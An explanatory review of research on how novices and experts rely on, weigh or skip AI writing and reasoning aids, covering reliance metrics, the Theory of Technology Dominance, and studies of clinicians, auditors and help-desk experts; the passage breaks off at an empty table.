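# How experienced and novice users rely on AI writing and reasoning aids, and when they skip them

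## Reliance, expertise and an early theory of decision aids

An AI writing aid supplies text or another work product, which the user accepts, edits or discards. A reasoning aid offers an answer, recommendation, explanation or critique to someone working on a problem. Doctors, programmers, auditors and students use both. Less experienced people tend to build on what the tool gives them, while people who know the work well often don't use it. Researchers were already studying this difference in the 1980s and 1990s, when the tools were expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge. One of the early theories came from accounting.

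Whether a user is right to rely on an AI aid depends on how good the AI is on that kind of case, how good the user is alone, and what the user would otherwise do. For example, two doctors in one hospital might have the same aid for drafting discharge letters. The trainee opens the draft every time, changes a line or two and signs. The specialist has written thousands of these letters and never opens it. Signing after light edits is sensible if the drafts are better than what the trainee would write. Ignoring the drafts is sensible if the specialist can write a good letter in two minutes and would need three to check a draft. But if the drafts get doses wrong and the specialist's own letters tend to omit the follow-up plan, both doctors are making a mistake by doing the same things.

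### Following the AI, rightly and wrongly

Reliance is the extent to which a user's final decision or product incorporates what the AI supplied. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, stress that it is a matter of degree. Reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, so a survey of how much users trust a tool is weak evidence of how they use it.

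Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or worse than what the user would have produced alone. Under-reliance means rejecting or not consulting output that would have improved the result enough to justify using it. The simplest way to identify the two errors is to check whether the AI was right and whether the user followed it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in three quarters of the trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They followed correct advice in about 54% and incorrect advice in about 15%.

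| | User follows the AI | User does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (75% of trials) | Correct reliance: 54.2% | Under-reliance: 20.8% |
| AI is wrong (25% of trials) | Over-reliance: 15.3% | Correct self-reliance: 9.7% |

Participants followed about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the correct advice, so they were more likely to over-rely on the AI when it was wrong than to under-rely on it when it was right. Under-reliance was more common overall only because the AI was usually right, which gave people more chances to reject good advice.

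The same experiment shows how a summary score can mislead. When participants saw separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, the share of trials in which they followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. The score rose because they accepted more advice overall, not because they had become better at judging it. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). With an AI that was right half the time, the same behaviour would have raised the score by only about half a point.

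The table also omits what the user would have answered alone. Raees and Papangelis list eight combinations of the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer, each right or wrong. If all three are wrong, the table records over-reliance, although the AI may have had no effect on the answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter method that counts only cases where the user and the AI disagree and one of them is right. It measures how often users who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often users who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

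Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the user would solve better alone. By this definition, the trainee can start from a draft with one wrong date without over-relying, if the draft is still better than the letter she would have written. But she over-relies if she leaves in the wrong date when she would have got it right herself.

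Whether people rely on AI too little or too much seems to depend on their skill. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams playing a question-answering game with two AI advisers, strong teams relied on the AI too little, weak teams relied on it too much, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to take useful help. When they started with a correct answer, they switched to the AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time.

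Over-reliance and under-reliance may not be equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, her supervisor and her peers to guide her, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This is a good reason to worry more about over-reliance in medicine, provided those other sources of guidance are adequate. Where they are poor, rejecting good advice also causes harm to patients that no one records in an incident report.

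### Why skipping falls outside the table

Skipping means leaving available assistance unopened or unread. The specialist with the discharge letters has neither followed nor overruled the AI, because she does not know what it wrote. Unlike someone who rejects a draft after reading it, someone who skips it has judged the tool or the kind of case in advance, rather than the draft itself.

So it makes more sense to judge the specialist's habit of skipping drafts than to judge a single skip by what that draft happened to contain. Suppose each draft takes a minute to read, and reading a hundred of them would improve four routine letters. If the drafts would only correct commas, she should keep skipping them. If they would add missing drug allergies, she should read every draft, and her habit is a form of under-reliance. Experiments that put the advice on the screen in every trial cannot detect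 this kind of under-reliance.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures separately how often people try to get advice and how often they see it. In some rounds of a forecasting task, participants had to type a code before they could see the AI's recommendation. When the code had ten characters, they tried to get the advice in about 42% of rounds under each of two time limits. They saw it in 29.7% of rounds under the longer limit and 19.6% under the eight-second limit. So some people who go without advice wanted it but gave up or ran out of time. Others never ask for it. Always consulting the AI and never consulting it were both more common than chance would predict.

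### Four things that pass for experience

Researchers often use "experienced users" to mean different things. Domain expertise is demonstrated skill in the task, which researchers can measure directly by having people do the task without the AI. Years in a job are easier to count, so researchers often use them as a proxy for skill, though not always a good one. Sutton and colleagues concede that most tests of their theory used experienced decision-makers whom few would call experts.

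Perceived expertise, or how skilled people believe they are, can shape behaviour by itself. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) looks at an AI that sometimes withholds its advice. Users who considered themselves experts stayed willing to engage with it, while other users became less engaged.

Experience with AI tools is another kind of experience, and a veteran may have very little of it. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), seasoned auditors ranked data analytics and IT among their weakest skills. The researchers had the auditors write about either their strongest or their weakest skills, then gave them a specialist's advice on a client's aggressive valuation assumption. The advice always reached the same conclusion, and only the specialist's use of AI varied. According to Gies Business (2026), the business school that reported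 the findings, auditors who felt their AI skills were under threat defensively discounted good advice that drew on AI. This looks more like discomfort with the technology than expert judgement, though an observer could easily mistake it for the latter.

Few laboratory studies include experts. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Findings about how "users" treat AI advice are therefore mostly about novices, and the studies do not show that these findings apply to a senior radiologist or a staff engineer.

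### Four forms of help

The form of help also matters. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes an AI that people consult, one that drafts for them and one that acts for them, and its participants could decline all three. Feedback on work the user has already done is a fourth form.

Researchers have studied recommendations more than other forms of AI help because they are the easiest to score. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. A draft removes that first step, so the trainee who opens it before thinking about the letter has no earlier answer to compare it with, and neither does the researcher. Drafts are also rarely right or wrong as a whole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much of the draft's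 text and meaning remains in the final version, and whether the user achieved their goal. Both measures are needed because a user can rewrite every sentence of a draft and still keep its one false claim.

When an aid gives feedback, users attempt the task before seeing the aid's output, and their reliance shows in how they revise. An agent is a program that carries out the task itself, so the user may see only the finished result or a short report of it. Reliance then consists mostly of the decision to hand over the task, and otherwise depends on how closely the user checks the work.

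### The Theory of Technology Dominance

Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the Theory of Technology Dominance in 1998 to explain why expert systems had disappointed the large professional firms. A decade earlier, the firms had promoted these systems as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but by the late 1990s they had almost entirely abandoned them. Arnold and Sutton asked when professionals would rely on such a system and what would happen to them if they did. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an entry in an online catalogue of information-systems theories, defines "dominance" as the state in which the aid rather than its user has primary control of the decision. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2023) extended the theory in an accounting journal, keeping the eight original propositions with small changes and adding underlying explanations for the later ones.

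Four of the eight propositions concern who relies on the aid. Among people with low to moderate experience, reliance falls as experience grows (proposition 1). Reliance rises with the difficulty of the task (2). When experienced people find a task hard, their reliance also rises with their familiarity with the aid (3) and with "cognitive fit" (4), the match between how the aid works through a problem and how the user normally would. The extension replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", a match with how the user believes an expert would proceed, because experienced people do not always know the best method.

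Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) argue in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that the aid is a novice's only feasible way to solve the problem, so the other factors hardly matter. An experienced person can solve it without the aid and, as Williams (2020) explains in *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, gains from the aid only when using it takes less mental effort than working without it. The aid seldom saves effort on an easy case, which fits the specialist and her discharge letters.

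Propositions 5 and 6 concern the immediate effects of relying on an aid. When the aid has more expertise than the user, the less the user knows, the greater the risk of a poor decision (5). When the two are well matched, more reliance leads to better decisions (6). Firms bought these systems to spread expertise to people who lacked it, but the theory predicts the best results among people who already have it. A novice has to gather and interpret the facts that go into the system, and then cannot tell whether its answer is reasonable. Experts can interpret the facts and judge the answer, so they can treat the system as what Arnold and Sutton called an "electronic colleague", whose advice they can question.

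According to the extension, novices go wrong by putting their effort into operating the system instead of into the decision. They grow less watchful, so they miss problems the system does not flag and follow prompts they should have questioned. (Researchers in medicine and human factors call the tendency to follow automated output against other available evidence automation bias.) Novices also come to overestimate their knowledge, and they focus on the surface features of a case. Systems that take the user through fixed steps make these problems worse. For experts, the extension recommends systems that keep the user involved and show how the system uses information to reach a recommendation.

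According to the remaining two propositions, which concern effects over years, continued use erodes users' abilities in the domain (7), and widespread use slows the growth of knowledge in the profession (8), because more of its members learn from the same system and fewer are left to disagree with it. Proposition 7 does not distinguish between two processes that call for different remedies. An expert can lose a skill through disuse (deskilling in the strict sense), while a newcomer may never acquire it (a failure of skill formation). But the extension also proposes that systems designed to reveal the structure of a problem would help novices learn, and that building new tools might advance a field.

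### Experts who hand over the decision

The extension's most striking prediction is that experts who may choose when to take part will, over time, stop participating. Some designers favour "adaptive" systems, which let a skilled user either work through a case with the system or leave the case to it. Sutton and colleagues accept that this may help in the short run. But they expect that an expert who at first hands over a case now and then will work on cases herself less and less often, as the system performs well and other work presses. Without practice, her skill fades until she is closer to a novice and open to all the errors that the theory predicts for novices. Her reliance can then increase further, because by proposition 1 a person with less expertise relies more.

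In this theory, an expert who "opts out" leaves the decision to the system. A specialist who never opens the AI's draft instead makes every decision herself and practises on every case. She may miss useful help, but the theory gives no reason to expect her skill to fade.

The evidence covers only part of the slide. Sutton and colleagues cite a study in which even fairly short breaks left people less confident and less prepared to make decisions. They also cite a company whose finance staff could no longer do a tax task after a system had handled it for a few years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loss under automation. The finance staff stopped doing the task because their employer had automated it. Their case therefore supports the link from disuse to lost skill, but it does not show that experts who are free to take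 part gradually stop doing so, which was still conjecture.

### What had been tested by 2023

Researchers had tested the propositions about reliance most heavily, but seldom together. According to Sutton and colleagues, only a 2005 experiment by Clark Hampton tested all four at once. It strongly supported three. It could not effectively test the fourth, on familiarity, because every participant rated their familiarity with the aid as high.

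Sutton and colleagues also credit Williams with finding strong support for the whole reliance model in company records, which is a generous reading. They describe more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments, but according to the dissertation's abstract, Williams analyzed just over 4,900 transactions. Williams also did not measure how hard the task was, and Sutton and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the aid could stand in for it. But Williams found that people relied less on more complex aids. If complexity does stand in for difficulty, this result counts against proposition 2, which predicts more reliance on harder tasks.

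TheorizeIt lists three studies from 2002 to 2004 that tested propositions 5 and 6, which concern immediate effects, in tax work and insolvency. In the insolvency study, the aid increased novices' bias, while experts used it to moderate their own. Later results for proposition 6 were more mixed, which Sutton and colleagues attribute to systems that were not collaborative enough. They may be right, but this explanation makes the proposition hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which systems count as collaborative.

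Fewer studies tested the long-term claims, and most of those examined novices' failure to learn, since tracking the decline of experts' skills takes years. No study tested Proposition 8 directly, and its authors ask how anyone would know that a profession's knowledge had stagnated. Much of the new explanation was also conjecture. It draws on research on people monitoring automated equipment and searching the internet, and Sutton and colleagues say that others must check whether those findings apply to professional decision aids. The list of causes was also unsettled. Triki and Weisner (2014), reviewing the earlier tests, had proposed adding factors such as trust and confidence.

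The theory also assumes that the firm gives its staff the system as a replacement for a colleague, which not every firm does. In *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, most of them in large audit firms, and found that the firms generally left the use of AI tools optional, though a manager who did not use one had to explain why. Under such a rule, an experienced auditor first decides whether to use an AI tool at all. The theory's account of effort may help explain that choice, but it is incomplete.

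## Why experienced users skip help on familiar cases

People who know a task well often skip an optional AI aid when the case looks familiar. In *CaseMaster*, Ouyang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe five medical educators who did this with a tool designed for their students. The tool, CaseMaster, trains students to give oral case presentations, in which a doctor tells colleagues about a patient's symptoms, examination findings, likely diagnosis and treatment plan. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two stages. In the preparation stage, the model supplies examples, definitions and other material for a draft. In the reflection stage, it compares the student's version with a reference answer and points out mistakes.

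Each educator had 20 minutes to work on two patient cases while thinking aloud. All five spent very little time on the draft assistant, and said they had tried it mainly out of curiosity. They had seen many similar cases and felt confident without it. One said a rough draft formed automatically during the analysis: "it's almost effortless at this point." But all five valued the reflection stage, largely for its use in teaching. One thought the model had graded the two presentations better than some teachers would.

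The students found the drafting help more useful. Nine of the 12 who tried CaseMaster said the preparation stage had noticeably improved their drafts, and those with little practice at presenting said it clarified their thinking. One student who already helped train others preferred to arrange ideas on slides. Both newer and more practised students appreciated the feedback.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that drafting help may not be essential when users know the type of case very well or when they prefer to approach it intuitively. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study had only five educators, three of whom had helped to design the tool. All the cases were orthopaedic, and the educators found them easy, so the study cannot show what they would have done with a hard one. The study also didn't test whether skipping the drafting help made their presentations less accurate.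 Finally, the educators were reviewing teaching software, and a doctor with a real patient has more to lose by missing something.

### How experts recognise a case

The educator whose draft formed by itself was describing something that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied in fire commanders in the 1980s. They interviewed the commanders about decisions they had made under pressure. Most had thought of one option and carried it out, although the researchers had expected them to compare at least two.

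Klein called this process recognition-primed decision making. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar type, so she knows which signs to watch, what to expect, what goal is realistic and which action usually works. She then imagines carrying out that action and goes ahead if she expects it to work. If she foresees a problem, she adjusts the plan, and if she can't fix it, she considers the next action that comes to mind. When events don't match her expectations, she reconsiders what type of situation she is facing.

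On a familiar case, an expert therefore already has an answer when the AI draft arrives. Reading the draft and comparing it with her own answer takes more work than writing her answer down. Klein's model thus explains the claim in the Theory of Technology Dominance that an aid saves an expert little effort on an easy case. A novice has few stored patterns and must build an answer from rules, textbooks and searches, so a draft saves her real work.

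Feedback fits the expert's process better, because she receives it when she would be checking her answer anyway. This may partly explain why experienced users liked CaseMaster's reflection stage. On a rare case, recognition fails or brings to mind the wrong pattern. The expert then has to think through the case step by step, and has more reason to ask for help.

### When intuition deserves trust

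An answer that comes quickly and easily may still be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein, who had spent his career studying skilled intuition, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his studying its errors, agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict the outcome, and the person must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't, however experienced they are.

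Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A professional can be skilled at one part of a job and have little skill at another, yet feel equally sure of both. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman compared anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of their actions, with radiologists, who seldom learn what they missed.

A specialist who has written thousands of discharge letters may never open the AI's drafts of them. She has good reason to trust her sense that a letter is clear, but much less reason to trust her sense that it is complete. If a letter is confusing, the family doctor who receives it may phone her. If it leaves out the follow-up plan, the patient may fall ill again and go to another hospital without the specialist ever finding out.

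### When help is worth its cost

A simple rule captures most of the choice. A user should consult the aid when

V(p1 − p0) > c

Here p0 is the probability that the user gets the case right alone, and p1 is the probability with the aid. V is the value of a correct result, and c is the effort of reading and checking the AI's output. Because p1 measures the user's accuracy with the AI rather than the AI's accuracy alone, it is lower if the user tends to follow bad advice, and it can fall below p0.

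In the illustrative examples below, a correct result is worth 100 minutes of the user's time.

| User and case | p0 | p1 | Expected gain (minutes) | c (minutes) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, familiar case | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 | 4 | Skip |
| Novice | 0.70 | 0.88 | 18 | 6 | Consult |
| Expert, rare case | 0.75 | 0.88 | 13 | 4 | Consult |
| Expert who wrongly believes p0 is 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 8 | 4 | Consult |

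Even a perfect AI would not be worth consulting on the familiar case, because it could raise the expert's accuracy only from 0.97 to 1. That gain is worth three minutes, and checking the output takes four. Developers who want her to open the aid would do better to make its output quicker to check than to make it more accurate. If the stakes were higher, and a correct result were worth more than 400 minutes, even a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy would justify four minutes of checking.

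The novice takes longer to check the output, but gains so much accuracy that consulting the aid is still clearly worth it. When the expert faces a rare case, she needs help almost as much as the novice does because, despite her seniority, she is much less accurate on such cases than on familiar ones.

In the last row, the expert thinks the case is familiar. She expects the aid to take four minutes to use and to provide a benefit worth about one minute, so she skips it. The benefit would actually have been worth eight minutes. Over a hundred such cases, she gets about 15 wrong, compared with about seven if she had used the aid. She can't see that skipping it is a mistake, because being wrong feels the same to her as being right and she never sees the AI answers that disagree with hers. She would have to learn how her past cases turned out, or read the AI's output on a sample of the cases she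 normally skips, to find out.

Drafting aids can save writing time as well as improve accuracy, so for these aids the rule needs to subtract the time saved from c. A draft that saves more time than it takes to read and correct is worth opening even when it makes the result no more accurate. The rule also covers only the current case, so it leaves out any effect on what the user learns or forgets.

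### Maritime experts who never used the drafts

In *Using LLM-Generated Draft Replies to Support Human Experts*, Bach, Babic and colleagues (2024) studied the help desk at DNV, a company that certifies ships. Technical experts known as case handlers answer ship managers' questions there, such as what to do about a broken radar. In early 2024, DNV added a button that case handlers had to press each time they wanted a draft reply. The system found the three most similar cases among about 600,000 past ones and passed them, with the new question, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

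Of the 74 case handlers who answered a survey in May and June 2024, 23 had never used the drafts. Six of the 23 had no access, and five had access but chose not to use it. The other 12 gave "other reasons". Some had forgotten about the feature or had not yet made time for it, while others thought the drafts too generic or found it faster to write the reply themselves. Excluding the six without access, between 5 and 17 of the remaining 68 respondents (7% to 25%) decided against the drafts.

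Those who declined said the drafts were often wrong or incomplete and did not help with specialised or urgent cases. They also felt that correcting someone else's text took more effort than writing their own. In terms of the rule, they expected to spend a lot of effort for little or no gain in accuracy.

Handlers with more years in the job were more likely to have never used the drafts. All four handlers with less than a year's experience had tried them. The share who never had was 26% among those with one to five years' experience, 22% at five to ten years, 38% at ten to fifteen, and 53% above fifteen. Bach and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in experience between users and non-users, but their test ignored the order of the experience groups. A test for a steady trend on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone would produce a trend this strong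 about one time in fifty. This result is only suggestive because the trend test was chosen after seeing the data, which makes a significant result easier to find. Some of the longest-serving handlers may also have been among the six without access, and years in the job are only a rough measure of skill.

The handlers said they trusted the drafts more on simple inquiries with clear procedures, and found those drafts easier to check. For complex inquiries they turned to colleagues and to people on board the ship. These comments complicate the idea that experts want help mainly on unfamiliar cases. A system that works from similar past cases is likely to do best on common questions and worst on unusual ones. An expert could then reasonably skip it on both, because she can answer the common questions well enough herself and the AI's answers to the unusual ones are too poor. In the table, the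 rare case is worth consulting on only because the example assumes that the AI still helps there.

Draft quality also varied. Bach and colleagues compared 2,306 drafts with the replies that handlers eventually sent, and the similarity scores fell into two clusters. Some drafts matched the reply moderately well, while others had little in common with it, often because they contained generic requests for more information. Handlers could not know which kind they would get until they had pressed the button and read the draft.

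Of the 51 handlers who had used the drafts, 86% disagreed that the drafts were accurate, yet 78% intended to keep using them. Only a third said they used them frequently. GPT-3.5 is a very old model by current standards, so the complaints about accuracy may no longer apply, but the complaint about the effort of editing may still apply.

### Drafted replies to patients

Usage logs from hospitals cover far more replies. Many American patients can message their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals use a language model to draft the replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three early pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. The share of drafts used in that pilot later rose to 35.8%,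 after 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports on a larger set of logs from a New York health system, where 75 professionals used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* adds that the study covered more than 55,000 messages, and that staff could start from the draft, a blank reply or their usual reply screen. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its instructions to the model, especially among physicians, who preferred shorter drafts. So at least some of the early reluctance seems to have been about the drafts rather than about using AI. But in the pilot where use began at 17.5%, new instructions reduced the number of complaints without increasing use.

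*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found higher figures at a hospital where the working language was not English. Clinicians there started from the draft in 58% of replies, though some deleted more than 90% of its text. Among the 43% who kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of its words remained in the final message.

The same study gives a rough measure of c. With a draft, clinicians spent about 53 seconds reading before they acted, compared with 34 seconds without one. They then spent 74 seconds writing instead of 88. The draft added 19 seconds of reading and saved 14 seconds of writing, and the difference in total time was not statistically significant. If a draft adds almost no time, even a small improvement in the reply makes it worth using, and the clinicians may have valued the phrasing or the reduced mental effort. But these figures are averages, and a clinician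 who types quickly and knows the patient would save less than 14 seconds of writing and would still have to read the draft.

Missing information can add to the work of using a draft. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that Dartmouth researchers analyzed more than 146,000 primary care conversations and found that the drafts often missed clinical context and doctors had to edit them. A doctor who saw the patient last week may notice at once what is missing and find it quicker to start again. A broader review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found that drafts were little used in real-world pilots and almost always needed editing.

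Clinicians may read drafts they don't use, so low use doesn't show that they skip them. The draft usually appears directly below the patient's message, and a log of used drafts can't distinguish a clinician who read and rejected one from a clinician who never looked. The New York system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that received no response. Measuring how often clinicians skip drafts would require a record of what they opened or read.

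These studies also compare clinicians by role and don't report draft use by years of experience. In one of the early pilots, nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the tool, but role is not a measure of experience, and nurses and doctors often answer different kinds of message. The hospital logs therefore can't show that senior clinicians skip drafts more often than junior ones.

### Doctors' questions outside their own field

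The evidence on career stage is better for one reasoning aid, OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research published in October 2026 on about 950,000 American clinicians who used the platform. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports figures from that study showing that physicians within ten years of graduation accounted for about two and a half times as much of the use as their share of the workforce would predict (a use ratio of 2.54). Residents and fellows, who are still in training, had the next highest ratio, at 1.84.

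Doctors early in their careers use the platform more, but trainees were not the heaviest users, so use does not simply fall with experience. Trainees may have supervisors to ask, while newly independent doctors have to answer more questions alone. Younger doctors may also be more comfortable with the technology, whatever their skill. The data can't separate these explanations.

Depending on their specialty, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions concerned something outside their own field. This fits the example of an expert facing a rare case, who knows medicine but not this part of it. *OpenEvidence (2026)*, a French-language article on the study, points out that doctors are often using the AI where they find its answers hardest to check. An expert's p0 is lower outside her field, which favours consulting the AI, but checking its answers takes her longer and she is more likely to miss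 an error.

The percentages do not prove that doctors skip the tool on familiar cases. Emergency doctors asked the highest share of questions outside their field, but they treat conditions from other specialties every day, such as heart attacks, fractures and infections. To measure skipping, researchers would need to know how many familiar and unfamiliar cases each doctor saw and how many questions they asked about each kind. The study also measured only use, not whether the questions led to better treatment. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

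### Effort, urgency and the reasons people give

Much of the evidence on why people skip help comes from asking them, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. Each participant saw 15 pairs of email scenarios and chose the scenario in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft. The 16 scenarios covered every combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether the reply took much effort to write, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine.

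Effort was the only feature that reliably predicted participants' choices. Its correlation with how strongly people preferred AI help for a scenario was 0.597, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four features afterwards, they put urgency (average rank 2.06) first, ahead of effort (2.18). In the reasons they wrote down while choosing, 20.3% mentioned urgency or time pressure, compared with 66% in their reflections at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that deadlines are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

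The paper overstates this result by calling it a complete inversion of preferences, since the average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 are nearly tied. The practical difference was also small. A rule based on participants' stated priorities predicted 57.7% of their choices, one based on their actual behaviour predicted 61.3%, and one that weighted all four features equally predicted 58.9%. The emails were imaginary, and participants had to choose one from each pair for AI help even if they would have refused it for both.

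Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the explanations in the other studies. The CaseMaster educators said they skipped the draft assistant because they knew the cases, and some maritime experts said they avoided the drafts because of inaccuracies. Both explanations are reasonable, but they also make the speaker sound competent, and neither study checked them against a record of which cases people sought help with.

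If people do want AI drafts because writing takes effort, experienced writers should want them less, because the same email takes them less effort. An email with a plan for handing over a project might take a new manager an afternoon and a veteran ten minutes. The new manager would then want a draft and the veteran would skip it, even if they trusted the AI equally. Lai and colleagues did not measure how skilled their participants were at writing such emails, so their study does not test this prediction.

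## How novices and experts weigh advice once they have seen it

After seeing the AI's answer, a user has to decide how far to change her own. Psychologists studied this decision with human advisers long before they studied it with AI. In their standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, they record the participant's answer before and after the advice, because agreement alone does not show that the advice had any effect. In *Under what influence*, which covers four medical studies with 330 clinicians, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found that clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's influence on the quality of those decisions varied widely.

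### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers calculate how far the participant moved towards the adviser:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, the AI predicts 6, and the doctor changes her estimate to 9. She has moved one day out of a possible four, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the AI's prediction or that half the group ignored it and half adopted it.

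People usually give advice too little weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) explain in *Algorithm appreciation* that someone who hears one randomly chosen person's opinion should generally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of 0.30 to 0.35. In one of the paper's experiments, they gave only 0.34 to an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates, when the right weight was close to 1.

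The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the two sets of errors are independent, and neither side tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

w = user's average squared error / (user's average squared error + adviser's average squared error)

A novice whose typical error is twice the AI's should give the AI's answer a weight of 0.8, while an expert whose typical error is half the AI's should give it 0.2. An expert who barely changes her answer after seeing the advice may therefore be weighing it correctly.

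### Switching in 100 cases

A doctor choosing between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" can't move partway toward the AI's answer. For choices like this, researchers measure how often the user switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right (the wrong-to-right rate) and when only the user is right (the right-to-wrong rate). If the two rates are equal, the user follows bad advice as readily as good advice.

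In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, an AI is right in 80 and a novice working alone is right in 60, with unrelated errors. Both are right in 48 cases, only the AI in 32, only the novice in 12, and neither in 8. If the novice switches to the AI's answer in 75% of their disagreements, he corrects 24 wrong answers and changes 9 right answers to wrong ones, which brings his total to 75 right.

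An expert who is right in 85 cases has less to gain from switching to the AI's answer than the novice does, and more to lose. Only the AI is right in 12 cases, and only she is right in 17. If she switched as often as the novice, she would correct 9 answers and spoil about 13, leaving her with 81 right, fewer than if she worked alone. If she instead switched in 40% of the cases where only the AI is right and 10% of those where only she is, she would get 88 right, more than either she or the AI would alone.

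| User | Right alone | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Final score, AI right in 80 | Final score, AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who switches often | 60 | 75% | 75% | 75.0 | 86.3 |
| Expert who switches often | 85 | 75% | 75% | 81.3 | 92.5 |
| Expert who switches selectively | 85 | 40% | 10% | 88.1 | 90.3 |

With an AI that is right in 95 cases, the selective expert is less accurate than the expert who switches often. She still spots most of the AI's mistakes, but it now makes few, and she still rejects 60% of the correct advice that would fix her own. At these switching rates, she falls behind once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. An expert who formed her habits with an older tool may keep them after an upgrade, and she will not be able to tell from her own work that they now make her less accurate than switching more often would.

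Real errors are rarely independent. People and AI often stumble on the same hard cases, which leaves fewer disagreements from which either could benefit.

### Experienced people who gave advice less weight

Logg and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that experts discount algorithms. In one of their early experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

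A later experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight and made three forecasts, such as whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The online workers again relied more on advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on advice of either kind, so their reluctance was not specific to algorithms.

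Logg and colleagues conclude that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate than the online workers when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. That conclusion rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was not consistently good. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, the advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on when Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union. It scored 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack, because it gave a 12% chance to an outcome that then happened. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that someone would have scored by answering "50%" to all three questions. The evidence that professionals gave advice little weight is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so made them less accurate.

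Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, found a similar contrast in education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online research panel to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which mostly means praising effort rather than talent. Everyone first completed a short lesson on good praise. GPT-4, a model from 2023, supplied the advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right 80% of the time. The table compares judgements made without AI and judgements made with GPT-4's verdict but no explanation.

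| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Non-tutors, no AI | Non-tutors, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
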